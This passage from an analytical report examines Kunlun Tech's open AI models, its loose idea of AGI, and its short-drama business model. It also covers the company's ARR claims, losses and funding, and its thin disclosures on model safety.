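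Skywork-SWE-32B, released in June, was trained to fix software on about 8,000 successful attempts by AI agents. It solved 38.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark drawn from real software projects, and 47.0% when it could make several attempts at each problem and choose among them.

### Video, music and world models in 2026

Kunlun Tech's main models in 2026 include SkyReels-V4 for generating video with matching sound, Mureka V9 for music and Matrix-Game 3.0 for interactive worlds. The company also has a language model for agents, SkyClaw-v1.0.

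On 15 October it released Matrix-Game 4.0. This uses a conventional game engine to track objects, physics and rules and to draw a simple picture of the scene, which a video model turns into a detailed one. Players can also ask for new rules in ordinary language, and a coding agent writes them into the game.

This design makes it easier to keep the world consistent, because the video model doesn't have to keep track of where everything is. It also means the AI generates only part of the world. The company says the system runs at 60 frames a second on a single Nvidia RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, and responds in under 150 milliseconds. The picture is only 480p, well below high definition. TechNode's *Kunlun Tech releases open-source AI game system* (2026) lists weights, code for running the model, a browser demo and game assets as part of the release, but no training data.

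Kunlun Tech's open releases have spread from text to video and world models. The video model SkyReels-V2 and the world model Matrix-Game 2.0 came out in 2025, alongside reasoning and reward models. Later releases have tended to include less training data than Skywork-13B and the first reward models did, with Skywork-OR1 as the main exception.

### Use by other developers

Kunlun Tech counts 82 models and 14 datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. The model total counts each size of a model separately, so Reward-V2 alone adds eight. These totals are also a poor measure of how much the models and datasets are used. Skywork's Hugging Face page for Skywork-13B showed 68 likes in September 2025, almost two years after the model's release.

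The reward models have had more influence. Liu and colleagues counted 16 models in RewardBench's top 20 in mid-2025 that used the same base model as Skywork's or very similar training data. INF-ORM, which was trained on Skywork's data, overtook the Skywork model that had previously led the benchmark. Kunlun Tech tends to quote its models' ranks from launch day, which, as this case shows, can quickly go out of date.

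Other researchers have also built on the company's world models. They used Matrix-Game 2.0 as the starting point for Solaris, which generates a shared Minecraft world from several players' viewpoints.

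## What the company means by AGI and how it pays for the work

Kunlun Tech uses the term AGI loosely, for AI that lets one person produce what used to take a whole company.

In its annual report for 2025, Kunlun Tech calls AGI an economic question and no longer a philosophical one. It connects AGI with the "one-person company", a business in which a single creator has tools as good as a professional firm's. It also says the goal of AGI has undergone an "epic convergence" as people and organisations become more productive. This seems to mean that many ideas of AGI have narrowed to productivity.

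Kunlun Tech says achieving AGI is part of its mission, but it gives no test for this idea of AGI, so it's hard to say what would count as reaching it. AGI usually means a system that can do most mental work, but under Kunlun Tech's definition, wider use of its creative tools could already count as progress.

The group's strategy is still "All in AGI and AIGC", its motto from 2023. In March 2026 the company added a more detailed plan, which has two names because people count different parts of it.

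| Name | Used by | What the numbers count |
|---|---|---|
| 4+3 | Kunlun Tech's annual report | Four types of model (video, music and audio, world, and text and multimodal) and three platforms (short dramas, music and games) |
| 3+1 | Zhou, and press reports of his speech | The same three platforms and one agent, Skywork Super Agents |

Both versions rest on the same four types of model. A general chatbot is not among the platforms in either.

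### Zhou's platforms and Fang's creators

According to 李, Zhou said at the Zhongguancun Forum that each platform would combine Kunlun Tech's models with content production and distribution, so that the company would control the whole chain. He described Skywork Super Agents as a general operating system for content creators around the world. The annual report describes a broader market for the agent, including office work and research for businesses. 李's account of the speech gives no date for AGI.

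Fang predicted at the same event that a billion creators might one day use AI to make content for seven billion people.

The two views are compatible, but Zhou wants Kunlun Tech to own the route from model to audience, while Fang's vision depends on a very large number of independent creators. The music app Mureka is close to what Fang describes, since its users can make songs and publish them to other listeners. Short dramas are further from it, since Kunlun Tech opened its drama-making tool, SkyProduction, to professional teams when it launched the tool in March 2026.

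In July, Fang told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference that 2026 was "the first year of world models". He predicted that these models would move from the screen into the physical world and change the games industry first. PR Newswire's *The First Year of World Models* (2026), a Kunlun Tech press release, presents this as a shift from generating content to understanding the physical world.

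The evidence in the release is weaker than that. Matrix-Game 3.5, the company's newest world model at the time, could retain a scene for about a minute. Its training data covered more than 1,200 game scenes, so it learned about space and movement largely from games. The model may be good enough to change how studios make games, but the evidence doesn't show that it understands the world outside them.

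In the release, Kunlun Tech also gives a commercial reason for open source. Giving models away encourages other developers to build on them, and those developers then all have to go through Kunlun Tech. The company compares this to Apple's iOS and describes three phases: "positioning, clearing, revenue sharing". In its annual report, by contrast, it presents open source as a way to share technology widely. If the press release is the better guide to its plans, the company could become less open once it has enough users to charge.

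To discuss jobs, the release uses an analogy from Jiao Juan, an analyst at Founder Securities. She argues that photography first destroyed the market for realist painting and only later led to cinema. By the same logic, people who make content today could lose work to AI well before new kinds of work appear.

### From cheaper content to more research

Kunlun Tech expects its AI business to work as a loop:

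1. Better models make dramas, songs and games cheaper to produce.
2. Cheaper and more plentiful content attracts users.
3. Those users' spending pays for more research.

AI probably makes dramas cheaper. Kunlun Tech says the time to produce an episode has fallen from weeks to hours across the industry. But the saving doesn't depend on Kunlun Tech having its own models. SkyProduction also uses two rival video models, ByteDance's Seedance and Kuaishou's Kling, and a competitor could use them too.

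Production is also a small part of the cost. In 2025 the direct costs of short dramas, including production, were 337 million yuan, while the group spent 4.182 billion yuan on marketing, up 82%. Even if AI had eliminated those direct costs, the group would have saved less than a tenth of what it spent on marketing.

Marketing took 51% of revenue in 2025 and 62% in the first quarter of 2026, which makes it hard to tell whether the content or the advertising attracts users. Managers replied that the spending was a strategic move to win the overseas short-drama market, according to ITBear. They said that users' long-term spending would cover the cost of attracting them, and that the ratio of marketing to revenue would return to a reasonable level.

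It hasn't done so yet. In the first nine months of 2026, marketing spending rose to 5.818 billion yuan, or 65% of revenue, according to Quartr's machine-written *Kunlun Tech Co Q3 2026 earnings summary* (2026). Compared with the same months of 2025, revenue grew by about 3.1 billion yuan and marketing spending by about 2.9 billion, so nearly all the extra revenue went on finding more customers.

Kunlun Tech says users of its free drama app, FreeReels, watch for more than an hour a day on average, which is some evidence that viewers stay. To judge the managers' argument, though, investors would need to know how much a typical viewer spends before leaving and how much it cost to attract that viewer.

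The link between sales and research is the weakest part of the loop so far. Drama revenue grew almost tenfold in 2025, but research spending rose only 8.6%, to 1.676 billion yuan, after Kunlun Tech reported a 59.5% increase for 2024. In the first quarter of 2026, research spending fell 11%, to 384 million yuan. The research figures also include work on Opera's browsers and conventional games, so the amount spent on AI models is smaller.

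The company calls research a strategic cost that will pay off gradually, and says it will protect core research while cutting other spending. For now, the AI business needs support from the rest of the group. Skywork AI Pte. Ltd., the subsidiary that runs the drama apps, music and games, lost 1.266 billion yuan in 2025, more than three times its 2024 loss. At the end of 2025, its liabilities exceeded its assets by 1.677 billion yuan.

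### What the ARR figure measures

Kunlun Tech promotes its AI business with annual recurring revenue (ARR), which it calculates by multiplying a recent month's receipts by twelve. Short dramas took in almost $36 million in December 2025, which gives an ARR of about $432 million. The company rounded this to "over $400 million".

The company booked 1.617 billion yuan in revenue from dramas in 2025, or about $227 million at the exchange rate implied by Opera's results. The run rate is nearly twice as high because the business grew quickly during the year. Receipts also include customers' advance payments, which a company books as revenue only when it provides the service.

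| Month | Short-drama receipts | Times twelve |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | About $10 million | $120 million |
| June 2025 | Over $20 million | $240 million |
| December 2025 | Almost $36 million | $432 million |
| March 2026 | Over $48 million | $576 million |
| July 2026 | About $58 million | $700 million |
| September 2026 | Almost $100 million | $1.2 billion |

The July announcement put ARR for the whole AI unit above $800 million. About $700 million of that came from short dramas, according to 虎嗅网, which worked out the July monthly figure from that total. The other $100 million or so came from AI tools, for which Kunlun Tech had not published an ARR before. Its accounts for 2025 show 205 million yuan, or about $29 million, from AI software. The two categories may not cover exactly the same products, but sales of AI tools must have grown very quickly for the new figure to be accurate.

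虎嗅网 mainly objects to the word "recurring" in "annual recurring revenue" (ARR). Software companies use ARR for money that customers have committed to pay through subscriptions and contracts. DramaWave's viewers pay for one drama at a time and can leave at any time. Other short-drama companies, such as ReelShort and DramaBox, do not publish an ARR.

The site still considers the measure reasonable, because monthly receipts have kept rising and customers are paying more in advance. The advance payments are weaker evidence than they look, because Kunlun Tech attributed their 74% rise in the first quarter of 2026 to Opera's advertising customers as well as to short dramas.

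虎嗅网 valued the AI unit at about 6 to 10 times its ARR to allow for the lack of contracts. It compared this with about 17 times sales for SoundHound, an American voice-AI company whose customers sign multi-year agreements.

The December figure already looks too low as a forecast of sales. Receipts have been higher in every month the company has reported since, and September's pace was above its target of $1 billion a year. Tiangong AI's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 reached 4.321 billion yuan, 82% more than in all of 2025. But ARR leaves out costs, so it doesn't show whether this growth is profitable.

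### Losses and one large gain

Kunlun Tech made a profit of 1.258 billion yuan in 2023. In 2024 it made its first annual loss since listing on the stock exchange. The table gives its results since then in billions of yuan.

| Period | Revenue | Net profit or loss | Excluding one-off items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5.66 | −1.59 | −1.64 |
| 2025 | 8.20 | −1.59 | −1.73 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 2.57 | −0.89 | −0.89 |
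| First half of 2026 | 5.36 | 1.09 | −0.46 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.58 | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| First nine months of 2026 | 8.94 | 0.003 | −1.55 |

Quartr's *Kunlun Tech Co (300418) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) gives the revenue and profit for the first half. The half-year loss excluding one-off items is the nine-month total minus the third-quarter figure.

Some reports put the 2025 loss at 1.73 billion yuan instead of 1.59 billion. The higher figure leaves out one-off items, mostly gains on financial assets, which reduced the loss by 133 million yuan. The higher figure was 5% larger than in 2024, which is why DoNews reported that the loss had widened, while the lower figure was almost unchanged.

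Both figures cover only Kunlun Tech shareholders' share of the loss. Other investors own parts of some subsidiaries and bear part of those subsidiaries' losses. With their share included, the group lost 2.117 billion yuan in 2025.

The company blames the 2025 loss mainly on research and marketing, but it also mentions investment losses. The accounts only partly support that second explanation. The company's shares in the live-streaming company Inkeverse (映宇宙) lost 348 million yuan in value, but because of gains elsewhere, mainly at Opera, the group's investments rose in value by 275 million yuan overall. A separate charge of 276 million yuan, mostly for past acquisitions that had lost value, cancelled out that gain.

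Investments hurt the group more in the first quarter of 2026, when it lost about 423 million yuan on them. Kunlun Tech said its investments fell with the stock market in March and recovered in April. The group spent 1.594 billion yuan on marketing in the same quarter.

Kunlun Tech's profit for the first half came from an accounting gain it recognised when other investors bought new shares in a subsidiary and it lost control of that company. The gain made up most of its 1.596 billion yuan of investment income in the first nine months. Quartr doesn't name the subsidiary, but it is almost certainly the AI chip company 艾捷科芯.

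The chip company raised 550 million yuan in April, 450 million from outside investors and 100 million from its own managers. Kunlun Tech's stake fell from 58% to 48.6%, so it stopped including the company in its group accounts, according to its board resolution of 17 April. The deal valued the whole chip business at 4.054 billion yuan, which would make Kunlun Tech's remaining stake worth almost 2 billion. A company that loses control of a subsidiary typically revalues the shares it keeps and books the increase as profit. That profit brings in no cash, and the money raised in this deal went to the chip company.

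Even the figures without one-off items depend partly on the stock market, because Kunlun Tech counts gains and losses at its investment subsidiaries as ordinary business. This probably helps explain why the company made a profit of about 430 million yuan on this measure in the second quarter of 2026, between two quarters of heavy losses.

### Finding the money

In 2025, Kunlun Tech's everyday business used 736 million yuan more cash than it brought in. The company covered the gap with a net 418 million yuan from its investments and 574 million yuan from loans and other financing.

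Kunlun Tech's operations brought in 89 million yuan more cash than they used in the first quarter of 2026, which the company presented as a sign that it was getting better at generating its own cash. But its unpaid bills rose by 593 million yuan in the same period, mainly for marketing. If it had paid those bills as they arrived, its operations would again have used more cash than they brought in.

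Kunlun Tech can still sell investments. It held 9.75 billion yuan of financial assets at the end of 2025, although it may not be able to sell its stakes in private companies quickly. Opera also makes money, and its Irish advertising subsidiary alone earned 378 million yuan in 2025.

In August 2026, the company agreed to sell another source of profit, its card-game business Xianlai Huyu, which earned 172 million yuan in 2025. The agreed price is about four and a half times that profit. The sale provides cash sooner and leaves managers with one less business to run, but it makes the group more dependent on Opera and AI.

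A Hong Kong listing could raise more money. Kunlun Tech's board approved the plan on 10 August, and the company would have 24 months from shareholder approval to complete it, according to its notice that day. The company said it wanted to list there to expand internationally and gain access to foreign capital.

### Coding tools, jobs and safety

Kunlun Tech is also trying to get more work from its own staff. In the February 2026 letter that made Codex or Claude Code compulsory, it linked the tools to a 50% gain in development efficiency. DoNews attributes the letter to the company without naming an executive, so it isn't clear whether the policy came from Zhou or Fang.

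The number of research staff had already fallen, from 1,554 at the end of 2024 to 1,457 a year later. The letter's choice of tools also shows that Kunlun Tech relies on American competitors for some of its most important work, even though it releases its own coding models.

The company says less about the risks of its models. In the annual report, it promises that its products will be safe, lawful, transparent and controllable, and says it has systems to protect users' data and privacy and to check content. It also says it helps draft standards for governing AI. Elsewhere in the report, it treats ethical problems mainly as a financial risk, because they could lead to fines, compensation claims or damage to its reputation.

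These statements don't describe any tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They also don't set a level of risk at which Kunlun Tech would delay a model or keep its weights private. These omissions matter more for a company that releases open weights, because it can't recall a model once others have downloaded it.
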